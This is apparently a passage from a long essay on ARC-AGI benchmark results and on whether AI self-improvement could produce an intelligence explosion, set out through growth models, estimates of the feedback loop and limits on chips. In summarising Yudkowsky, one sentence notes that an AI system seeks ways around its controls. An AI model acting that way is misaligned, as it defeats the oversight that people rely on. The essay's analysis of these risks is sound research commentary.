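Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test for this kind of intelligence. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and draw the answer for a new grid. In one task the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern, and in another to extend a line that bounces off obstacles. Grids are at most 30 by 30 squares, with ten possible colours. Test-takers get three attempts, and only an exact answer counts.

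The test's format is meant to control both experience and priors. It limits experience by giving every task its own rule and only a few examples. It limits priors to concepts people seem to have from birth, such as objects, small numbers, simple shapes and goals, and uses no words or familiar pictures. At least one of three people with high IQs solved each task, and Chollet reported that a typical person could solve most of them without practice. He also admitted having no evidence that scores predicted anything else, and called his hopes for the test "highly speculative".

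Machines made little progress for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a post by Chollet that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. Willison estimated that running 400 puzzles with the extra computing would have cost about $1.15 million.

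ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with rules that combine several steps. People took about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 on the first test. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that o3 scored 1–2% on ARC-AGI-2. By July 2026, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had passed 90% on both tests, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

### Games without instructions

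ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. Chollet suggested a similar format in his 2019 paper, where he wrote that a better test would let the test-taker interact with a task and would count how much feedback it needed. In the design described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial.

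The score depends on the number of moves. For each level a player completes, it is

(*h* / *a*)²

where *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the player's own number of moves, with a small capped bonus for beating the baseline. A player that needs twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Only moves count, and thinking is free, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes. A model may therefore simulate thousands of possible moves before it makes one.

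Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. This is what it means by saying that humans can solve 100% of the games. The baseline for a level is the upper median result among the people who completed it, for example the third best of five. At the March 2026 launch, the baseline was the second best of the ten, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The newer, easier baseline probably explains much of the rise in Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.25% in March to 0.50% in the April version of the paper, where it was the highest of any model.

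Specialised programs had done better on early games. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best entry in a July 2025 preview used a small neural network that learned by trial and error, and scored 12.58%. General models scored well below that for some time. Alberto gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for OpenAI's new model on the 55 unpublished "semi-private" games, one from each of two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes a model each screen, returns its moves and determines what it remembers. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses long histories.

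| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

Astra cost less in total when it reasoned more, because it finished the games in fewer moves. On 28 October, EconoTimes (2026) still reported the same two best results.

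Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that it used 51.7% fewer on average. But it cost far more than a person would. The standard run cost about $475 a game and the best adapter run about $340. The designers meant each game to take a person no more than about 20 minutes, which would cost at most about $10 at $30 an hour.

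OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra appeared. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did three times as well when it could keep its reasoning and compress its history. It solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses, by contrast, that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning switched off, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

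TNW is right that many reports misled readers by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. But TNW's headline overstates the case, because keeping a record of earlier reasoning gives a model no knowledge of the games, and human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, while the adapter score is better evidence of what Astra can do with a working memory.

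### Efficient learning or heavy preparation

A high score could come from learning each game quickly, or from so much earlier practice that the games were hardly new. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this earlier practice produced high scores on its first two tests. A developer can have a model generate ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation's evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model, correctly matched the numbers 3 and 6 to green and magenta in its reasoning, although the foundation's prompt had mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours.

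Developers can also put their own ideas into a harness. Researchers built harnesses after seeing only three of the public games, and the foundation then tested them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The first milestone prize in the 2026 competition went to "The Duck", in which a small open model writes and runs Python code to work out each game (ARC Prize, 2026). The foundation does not accept scores on the 25 public games as evidence of progress, since a program that replays human moves gets 100% on them. *Schema* (2026) explains that outside researchers have to use those games anyway because the other sets are closed to general academic use.

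Several facts suggest that Astra learned the games efficiently. The foundation designed the private games to differ from the public ones, and it rejects a game if one program could solve both it and another game with much less code than two separate programs would need. Astra also behaved as a learner would, writing down each game's rules in a compact shorthand of its own and using it to track the state of play and plan moves. Gary Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of this kind, called the result "extraordinarily vindicating". Marcus (2026) also warned in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the system works or how robust the ability is, and he expects the system to do best where a computer can check the answers.

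The score cannot settle the question because counting moves measures only the experience a model uses during the test, while Chollet's formula also includes the priors (*P*) that the model brings from training. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes, and every large language model has more. If OpenAI trained Astra on many invented games, *P* would be high and Astra's intelligence, in Chollet's sense, would be lower than its score suggests. OpenAI has not published enough about the training to show whether it did.

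A cleaner test would be to freeze Astra and then commission new games with unfamiliar mechanics. If it again needed fewer moves than people, preparation for ARC-AGI-3 could not be the explanation. If its score collapsed, the critics would be right about efficiency. Even then, preparation would have worked quickly, since the best official score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months. A company could prepare a model for AI research in the same way wherever it can generate problems and check the answers.

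### Chollet's position after the new scores

Chollet has revised his view of what machines can do more than his view of what intelligence is. When o3 passed the first test, he called it a surprising step and wrote that everyone would need to update their intuitions about AI. A few weeks later he explained that passing meant a system had some fluid intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, but was little indication of how close the system was to the human level. In 2025 The Decoder reported his view that the era of simply enlarging models was over and that the field was moving towards systems that work out solutions to new problems as a programmer does.

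The ARC-AGI-3 paper, which lists him as the benchmark's designer, gives the fullest recent version of this view. It accepts that current models can automate any field in which they have enough knowledge and an exact way of checking answers. But it concludes that models remain "bottlenecked by human intelligence", because people must collect the knowledge and build the checks, and that machines able to adapt very efficiently and make paradigm-shifting innovations are "still well outside our reach". Less than five months after the paper's April version, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on nearly every level. ASCII.jp reports that the foundation then said mastering its test was not proof of AGI. But Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, says in a statement on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page that Astra is much better at learning efficiently and at solving problems in unfamiliar environments.

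Chollet's main argument against an intelligence explosion, which predates all these scores, is that new bottlenecks would prevent it. The 2026 paper identifies one such bottleneck, the human work of preparing each new field for automation, which would make progress depend on investment in one field at a time. This argument is weaker if a model can do some of that work itself, and it can, with the same puzzle-making loop that the foundation says defeated its earlier tests. In programming or mathematics, that loop would be a modest form of self-improvement.

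One can accept that machines learn poorly without accepting Chollet's conclusion. The podcaster Patel (2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*) has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, yet he expects superintelligence by 2030. These views are consistent if machines that learn inefficiently can still, with enough readily available practice, do the research needed to design machines that learn well.

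## How strong the self-improvement loop must be

Chollet's argument from the record of science does not depend on claims about bodies, culture or learning. He holds that self-improving systems advance in practice only linearly or along an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. Whether AI will do the same depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up AI research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Researchers can try to measure both.

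### Linear progress and the world economy

In the passages MIRI quotes, Chollet writes that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, and that mathematics is not advancing significantly faster than it did in 1920. He also claims that no complex real-world system keeps growing by a constant factor.

Yudkowsky's counterexample, the exponential growth of world economic output, refutes the general claim but gives little support to the idea of an intelligence explosion. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, and part of its growth comes from having more workers rather than from self-improvement.

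Whether progress counts as linear also depends on the unit used to measure it. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given test score to a third every year, and each cut lets a company's next model score seven points higher. The company's scores rise linearly while its efficiency grows exponentially, though both describe the same progress. Physics has no agreed unit of progress, so Chollet's comparison of two half-centuries is a judgement about how important their discoveries were.

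Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrated a different way of thinking about feedback with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A reactor's *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. If the neutrons released immediately had given a *k* of 1.0006 on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

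On this scale, Yudkowsky describes three possible futures for AI. In a "fizzle", each extra unit of thought achieves less than the one before, and millions of copies of John von Neumann accomplish only a little more than one. In a "combustion", AI gradually speeds up the world economy until it doubles every year or even every month. In an "explosion", an AI system improves its own software without waiting for anyone to build new factories. He expects growth to be much faster than in human history because people have never been able to use their discoveries to make their brains bigger or faster. He does not offer the reactor as evidence, and notes that an AI system, unlike uranium, looks for ways around its controls.

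Chollet's bottleneck argument amounts to the claim that *k* for AI is below 1 or would soon fall below it. Yudkowsky did not try to calculate *k*, but economists have since built models in which it can be calculated.

### The simplest growth model

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that *A* doubles when a given performance needs half as much computing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In its usual form, the growth rate of *A* is

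*c* · *L*^λ · *A*^(−β)

where *L* is the amount of research labour and *c* is a constant. λ measures the return to more research effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a month, and a lower value means that they partly duplicate one another's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With the same number of researchers, each doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 2^β.

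If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, halving the computing that software needs lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* is proportional to *A*. The growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β), and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The feedback strength, *r*, is λ/β. Each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more if it is below 1.

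With λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months, small differences in *r* have very large effects.

| | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 16.2 months | 12 months | 9.8 months |
| Third doubling | 21.7 months | 12 months | 8.1 months |
| Tenth doubling | 174 months | 12 months | 2 months |
| Time until efficiency has grown a thousandfold | 53 years | 10 years | 4.8 years |

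At *r* = 1.4 the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 67 months. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must stop holding before then. People who consider an explosion plausible accept this, including Eth and Davidson (2025), who write in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that *r* must eventually fall to zero because a fixed set of chips can only do so much. Growth therefore follows an S-curve in every version of the model, as Chollet says, and the dispute is about how high the curve goes before it flattens.

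They expect plenty of room for improvement above the human level. They calculate that a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 10²⁴ between birth and the age of 30, while developers already use close to 10²⁶ to train the largest models. If both figures are right, AI training could become at least a hundred times more efficient before it matched human learning. The brain figure is the weak point, because Mitchell criticises the same estimate for leaving out the body.

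The value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but not how soon anyone would notice. If the first doubling took 12 years instead of 12 months, the same process with *r* at 1.4 would take 67 years instead of 67 months. If λ were 0.5 because researchers often duplicate one another's work, the 67 months would become 127, even with *r* still at 1.4.

### Why harder ideas do not settle the question

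Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. He cites the pharmaceutical industry, which won approval for more than 40 drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. In agriculture, rich countries raised research spending by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%.

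His closest comparison to AI comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They divided the rate of progress in an industry by the research effort behind it. For computer chips, this measure of research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years only because the industry put eighteen times as much effort into improving them.

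This is weaker evidence against a self-improvement loop than it looks, because *r* for chips was high. Over those 43 years, research effort doubled a little over four times and chip capacity doubled about 21 times, which makes *r* roughly 5. Eth and Davidson report similar values, about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for the chips used in AI. They think both may be somewhat too high, because factories also improved through practice and larger scale.

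Falling research productivity shows that β is above zero, which means a constant number of researchers would make slower and slower progress. But in a self-improvement loop, the number of researchers grows as the software improves. The loop accelerates if their number grows faster than the work gets harder, so an eighteenfold fall in productivity can be consistent with acceleration.

Thorstad has a stronger case when he doubts that growth can last, since most forecasters think the doubling of chip capacity has already ended or will end this decade. An *r* of 5 in the past is therefore weak evidence about *r* after another thousandfold improvement. He also asks what quantity is growing. If machine intelligence had doubled every two years along with chips, machines would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and he asks what that could mean. The model avoids this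 problem by measuring efficiency, but a thousandfold rise in efficiency then means a thousand times as many AI researchers, or something equally useful, rather than a mind a thousand times more intelligent.

### Estimates of *r* for AI software

Eth and Davidson asked what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the stock of chips stayed the same. They defined *r* as the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which fits the simple model when λ is 1. Since this ratio can be measured while people still do the research, they could use historical data.

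Most of those data came from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. For image recognition, Epoch estimated that the computing needed to train a program to a given accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. It measured research effort by counting the people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning, the branch of AI that uses many-layered neural networks.

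| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (plausible range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of planning with limited resources | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is Eth and Davidson's own rough calculation. The typical algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by around 7%.

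They then adjusted the estimates upwards. Better ways of using a model after training, such as giving it tools, add to the gains from better training and might double *r*. New abilities, which measures of efficiency mostly miss, might double it again. Their best guess for *r* was between 1 and 4, with high uncertainty.

The lower end of that range does not exceed the threshold, and the evidence is thinner than a table of six fields suggests. Davidson and Houlden (2025) acknowledge in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that both their paper and the earlier one draw heavily on a single set of estimates. Counting authors is a crude measure of effort, and the doublings added for tools and new abilities are informed guesses. The studies also mostly measure the compute needed to train a program, whereas the loop depends on the compute needed to run it. In image recognition,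 training and running efficiency improved at nearly the same rate, with doubling times of 16 and 15 months.

The most serious problem is that computing power was growing throughout the period, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger experiments. Even so, the estimates shift some of the burden of argument to people who say that bottlenecks will stop the loop, because they have to explain why *r* would be lower in AI research than it was in most of these fields.

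### When AI does only part of the research

The simplest model assumes full automation, so it poorly describes any laboratory that still depends on people. Suppose AI labour accounts for a share *s* of research effort and a fixed number of people supply the rest, so doubling the AI labour multiplies total effort by 2^*s*. The loop then accelerates only if *s* × *r* is above 1. The AI share has to exceed 71% if *r* is 1.4, but only one third if *r* is 3, in which case acceleration could begin while people still did much of the work. If *r* is below 1, even full automation is not enough.

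This version is still generous to the loop because *s* stays constant. If there are tasks that only people can do, adding more AI labour helps less and less, and *s* falls. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Several researchers have observed that agents contribute to advanced research but make only the easiest improvements. A LessWrong post on the model, *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, points out that AI research can be autonomous and still have diminishing returns. A company would then spend on agents first and on people afterwards. The assumption behind many explosion models holds only when people no longer add anything.

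Cunningham and colleagues show how partial automation could produce a spurt of progress instead of an explosion. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI makes one a thousand times cheaper but can't improve the other, the total cost falls by only about half. Progress is rapid at first, then stalls unless AI learns to improve the second process too. Some processes also have little room to improve. A program that already uses its chips at 50% of their capacity can at most double its speed.

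They also distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities useful in the wider economy. A loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could therefore keep improving at optimising its own training, where a computer can check each result, without improving nearly as quickly at running a business or treating patients. A narrow breakthrough might also improve the broad abilities, for example if a system discovered a way to learn from far fewer examples.

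The simplest model leaves out a process that would strengthen the loop, in which companies use the money they earn from better AI to buy more chips and data. This economic loop is slower because companies have to build things. Eth and Davidson held hardware constant to see whether software alone could explode, so their test is strict.

### Measuring the loop in 2026

Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do, led a team that tried to estimate how strong the loop is at present. Their measure multiplies the extra research effort gained from a more capable model, the extra capability gained from more efficient software, and *r*. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1.

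They set *r* to 1 because software efficiency, research staff and the computing spent on experiments had each roughly tripled every year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch's data, doubling the computing used in training adds about 4.5 points, and they assumed that doubling software efficiency does the same. With *r* at 1, doubling efficiency has to double research effort, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%.

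The researchers compared this threshold with experience at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic staff estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive, a figure the researchers consider very likely too high. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. The researchers concluded that the loop was "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, although they thought it was getting stronger.

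The conclusion depends on inputs that nobody knows well. Their collected estimates of yearly growth in software efficiency range from 2.5-fold, for the first stage of training large models, to tenfold, for all kinds of improvement together. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With these inputs, and research effort still tripling each year, their formula gives the following strength for the loop.

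| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.47 | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most generous combination exceeds 1, and it probably overstates the strength of the loop. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has recently grown faster than threefold a year, *r* is lower than the value used in the right-hand column.

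The gain per point could also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, each would have added about 15%, which is right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gains probably are increasing, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calculation "very loose" in a METR note, also titled *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

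In September 2026, Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who is usually optimistic about technology, estimated a wider gap, with the loop needing to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In Cunningham's formula, with *r* at 1, a loop that weak means research productivity rises by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6 over the same 16 points. With Anthropic's fourfold figure, the loop would fall short by a factor of less than two.

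Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously eventually, but doubts that this will lead to a runaway without a major conceptual breakthrough. He argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Inside OpenAI, models working without human help completed 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, whereas on METR's coding tests the best model succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take people three hours. He grants that the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable. His evidence is strong on how far AI was from doing research alone, but it provides little information about *r*, which determines what would happen once AI could do so.

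Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay on his blog, thought the argument rested on many assumptions and that people would have to wait and see. Naam himself noted that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake. AI 2027 forecasts very rapid self-improvement, and its creators disagree with Naam more sharply. By his account, they still expect roughly the future they described and think events are following it more closely than they had predicted.

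Both estimates of the present loop predate METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. As of 22 November, METR's *Notes* listed no revised estimate of the feedback.

The 2026 estimates are compatible with Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4. Cunningham and Naam estimate the loop's strength while people still do much of the research, and Eth and Davidson estimate what it would be if people did none. If *r* is 1, as Cunningham estimates, full automation would bring the loop in the simplest model exactly to the threshold, so even a small error in *r* would decide whether the loop falls above or below it.

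### Why the pace of progress is a poor test

Rapid progress alone doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining. Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI improvements, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. It is the gain in research productivity that an improvement passes on to later systems, divided by how much the improvement makes further progress harder. Suppose a small advance could raise research productivity by 3%, half of this gain survives testing and integration, and the advance makes further progress 1% harder. The reproduction number is then 1.5, so the effect of the advance grows from one generation of AI to the next.

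In this model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. A company that spends heavily can therefore advance very fast even when its loop is below the threshold, and a loop that has just crossed the threshold may at first look like ordinary progress. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to measure how much each generation of models helps to build the next, as Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to do.

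Delay also limits how fast a loop above the threshold can grow, just as delayed neutrons did in Fermi's reactor. An improvement cannot help until it is part of a working successor. With a reproduction number of 2, its effect can double at most once per development cycle, however much computing power the company has. If a cycle takes six months, the loop cannot produce an intelligence explosion in days.

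Companies also learn from one another. Suppose that each improvement at either of two companies leads to an average of 0.6 further improvements at the same company and 0.5 at the other. Neither company could sustain the loop alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. An estimate based on one company's staff, such as Anthropic's, could therefore miss part of the loop. Burtsev presents his numerical scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts. He also shows how a loop can rise above the threshold and later fall back below it as ideas get harder to find, which produces an S-curve like Chollet's but with explosive growth in the middle.

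### Fast progress without an explosion

A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress, because it multiplies outside effort. In the growth model, if outside effort keeps growing at a steady rate, progress eventually settles at 1/(1 − *x*) times the pace it would have had without the loop, where *x* is the loop's strength. At 0.28, the value for a doubling of research productivity, progress becomes 1.4 times as fast. At 0.56, the value for Anthropic's fourfold estimate, it becomes 2.3 times as fast, and at 0.9, ten times. None of these would be an intelligence explosion, since progress would stop accelerating once it reached the new pace.

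In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that the combined growth of computing and software efficiency would be three times as fast by 2029. Experts gave a median chance of 20%, and people with strong forecasting records gave 8%. In the model, a loop of strength two thirds would eventually produce that speed-up.

Even a fizzling loop could be dramatic at first, since full automation would suddenly give a company far more researchers. Eth and Davidson suppose that software then doubles in the first month and that *r* is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about thirtyfold in a year, which they think is roughly comparable to the recent pace of AI progress from software and hardware combined.

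Their most extreme example starts with a doubling that takes only three days and sets *r* at 0.9. The first year brings about 30 doublings, compared with around six a year when they wrote, so five years of progress would happen in one. The second year brings about a year and a half of progress at the old pace, and the third about one year. Governments and companies would have one year to adjust to five years of change, even though a sceptic would be right that the loop was fizzling out from the start.

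## Chips, energy and the computing power research needs

The simplest growth model assumes a fixed stock of chips, which can run more AI researchers as software becomes more efficient. Dettmers argues that chips and software are both close to their physical limits, which would leave little room for improvement. Another objection is that extra researchers achieve little without extra computing power to test their ideas.

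### Dettmers's argument from physics

Dettmers published his case in December 2025. He starts from the fact that a chip has to bring numbers together from different places and then combine them. Smaller transistors, the switches that make up a chip, have greatly reduced the resources needed to combine numbers. Moving numbers still takes a lot of resources, and he writes that the amount grows with the square of the distance. His example is the cache, a store of data on the chip itself. Processors have several levels of cache built with the same technology, and the larger ones are slower because their data lies further from the circuits that calculate. Memory now takes up almost all the area of an AI chip, he says. Engineers could easily build a chip that did ten billion billion calculations a second, but no memory could supply data fast enough for it.

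Dettmers applies the same reasoning to software. Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer, which gathers information from distant parts of a text and then processes it locally. He thinks this design is already close to the physical optimum. He also thinks human brains have reached a limit, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support much larger brains in both herself and her baby. But digestion does not limit a data centre, which can draw on a power station.

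His next premise is that linear progress needs exponentially growing resources. Ideas within a field overlap, so later ones mostly refine earlier ones, and each further step takes several times the resources of the last. In particle physics, for example, experiments costing billions of dollars have mostly ruled out theories.

For years, better chips offset these rising costs. AI runs mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Dettmers claims that their performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that designers have since added features that each give a one-time gain. They introduced circuits specialised for multiplying tables of numbers, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores, and high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips in layers. They also shortened the numbers from 16 bits (binary digits) to 8 and then to 4. Shorter numbers are quicker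 to move and multiply but less exact, and they cannot be shortened below one bit.

Dettmers expected the remaining gains, from wiring whole racks of chips together more efficiently, to run out in 2026 or 2027. He said scaling, which means improving models by training them with more computing power, had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left. He thinks a superintelligent AI would face the same limits, so it could fill gaps in what machines can do but not extend the frontier.

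An intelligence explosion is still possible under the premise about exponential resources if better software supplies the exponential growth, as it does in the growth model. Dettmers's argument therefore depends on his claim that software has little room to improve, and he is not consistent about that claim. He calls the transformer nearly optimal but also warns large AI companies that new software could turn their hardware into a liability. He adds that the small Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai reach frontier performance without large resources.

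### Chip performance since 2018

GPUs have kept improving on the usual measure, performance per dollar, contrary to the claim that they stopped. Epoch AI divided the total computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. The result rose 2.5-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, a trend of about 49% a year. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance.

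Shorter number formats cannot explain this growth, because Epoch AI multiplies the number of calculations by the number of bits in each. A chip that does four times as many calculations on numbers a quarter as long gets the same score. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman measured 16-bit calculations alone and found growth of 36% a year, with further gains from shorter formats and Tensor Cores.

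Dettmers can answer that both measures count peak calculations, which he considers the cheap part of the work. The cost of running a real model is a fairer test because it includes moving the data. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, July 2026) compared Nvidia's new Rubin chips with its GB200, which reached customers in late 2024. Rubin produced text at about two thirds of the GB200's cost at ordinary speeds, and at about a third of it above 200 tokens a second per user. The Rubin figures came from the cloud company CoreWeave, which tested a pre-production rack on an older model, and Ibarra and colleagues had not verified them.

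Chips improved meaningfully in 2026, but many of the gains came from where Dettmers had predicted. He had named better high-bandwidth memory as one of the few advances left, and Rubin's memory transfers data 2.8 times as fast as the previous generation's. Rubin also has a format that stores a model's numbers in about 3 bits each. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that going from 8 bits to 4 made training 1.9 times as fast, but designers cannot halve the number of bits many more times.

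### Dan Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, answered Dettmers within days. He also works for Together AI, a company that rents out computing power. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he accepts that hardware has limits but thinks AI is far from reaching them. Leading training runs perform only about 20% of the calculations their chips could handle, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. He also argues that current models are a lagging indicator because developers trained them on older chips.

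If training uses 20% of the chips' capacity, even perfect programming could make it only five times as fast. Using the capacity Fu says is idle would therefore be another one-off gain, though a larger one than most on Dettmers's list. Some of the idle time probably also comes from the problem Dettmers describes, since chips often wait for data.

Fu's point still matters for self-improvement, because AI might be able to achieve this gain by itself. GPUs run small programs called kernels, and writing fast ones takes specialist skill. In a debate with Dettmers on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu said that AI agents had become useful even for writing kernels. The Rubin comparison also shows that software improves quickly. CoreWeave and Nvidia advertised a tenfold gain in output per megawatt at one speed, but they compared Rubin with a GB200 running 2025 software. Ibarra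 and colleagues found smaller gains when they ran July 2026 software on the older chips.

Dettmers agrees that agents are useful and denies only that they lead to runaway self-improvement. A month after his essay, he wrote that more than 95% of its text had come from an AI model working from his dictation.

### Whether scaling ran out in 2026

The two-year period Dettmers gave ends in December 2027, so a good year for AI in 2026 does not refute him. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows that companies were still scaling. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) quotes Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as writing that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips. Huang's company sells those chips, and he did not say how much of Astra's improvement came from using more of them.

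Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, recounts that Microsoft and OpenAI built an enormous machine to train a successor to GPT-4, but that the resulting model wasn't very good. Lockwood, who had himself supported the training of a massive model, concluded that ultra-large training runs were not worth their cost.

The best evidence for Dettmers's argument is that most of the recent growth in computing power came from higher spending. Epoch AI's quarterly table implies that the computing performance customers bought rose about 40-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, doubling roughly every six months. Better chips account for a factor of 2.5, and the remaining factor of 16 came from spending, which rose from $3.8 billion to $60 billion a quarter. If spending grew 16-fold again at the same pace, it would reach about $950 billion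 a quarter, or $3.8 trillion a year, by late 2028.

If spending levelled off instead, the performance bought each year would grow only as fast as chips improved. At 49% a year, it would double every 1.7 years. This would slow scaling considerably over the next few years, but companies would still have the chips they already own, and a software-driven loop could run on those.

### Experiment compute

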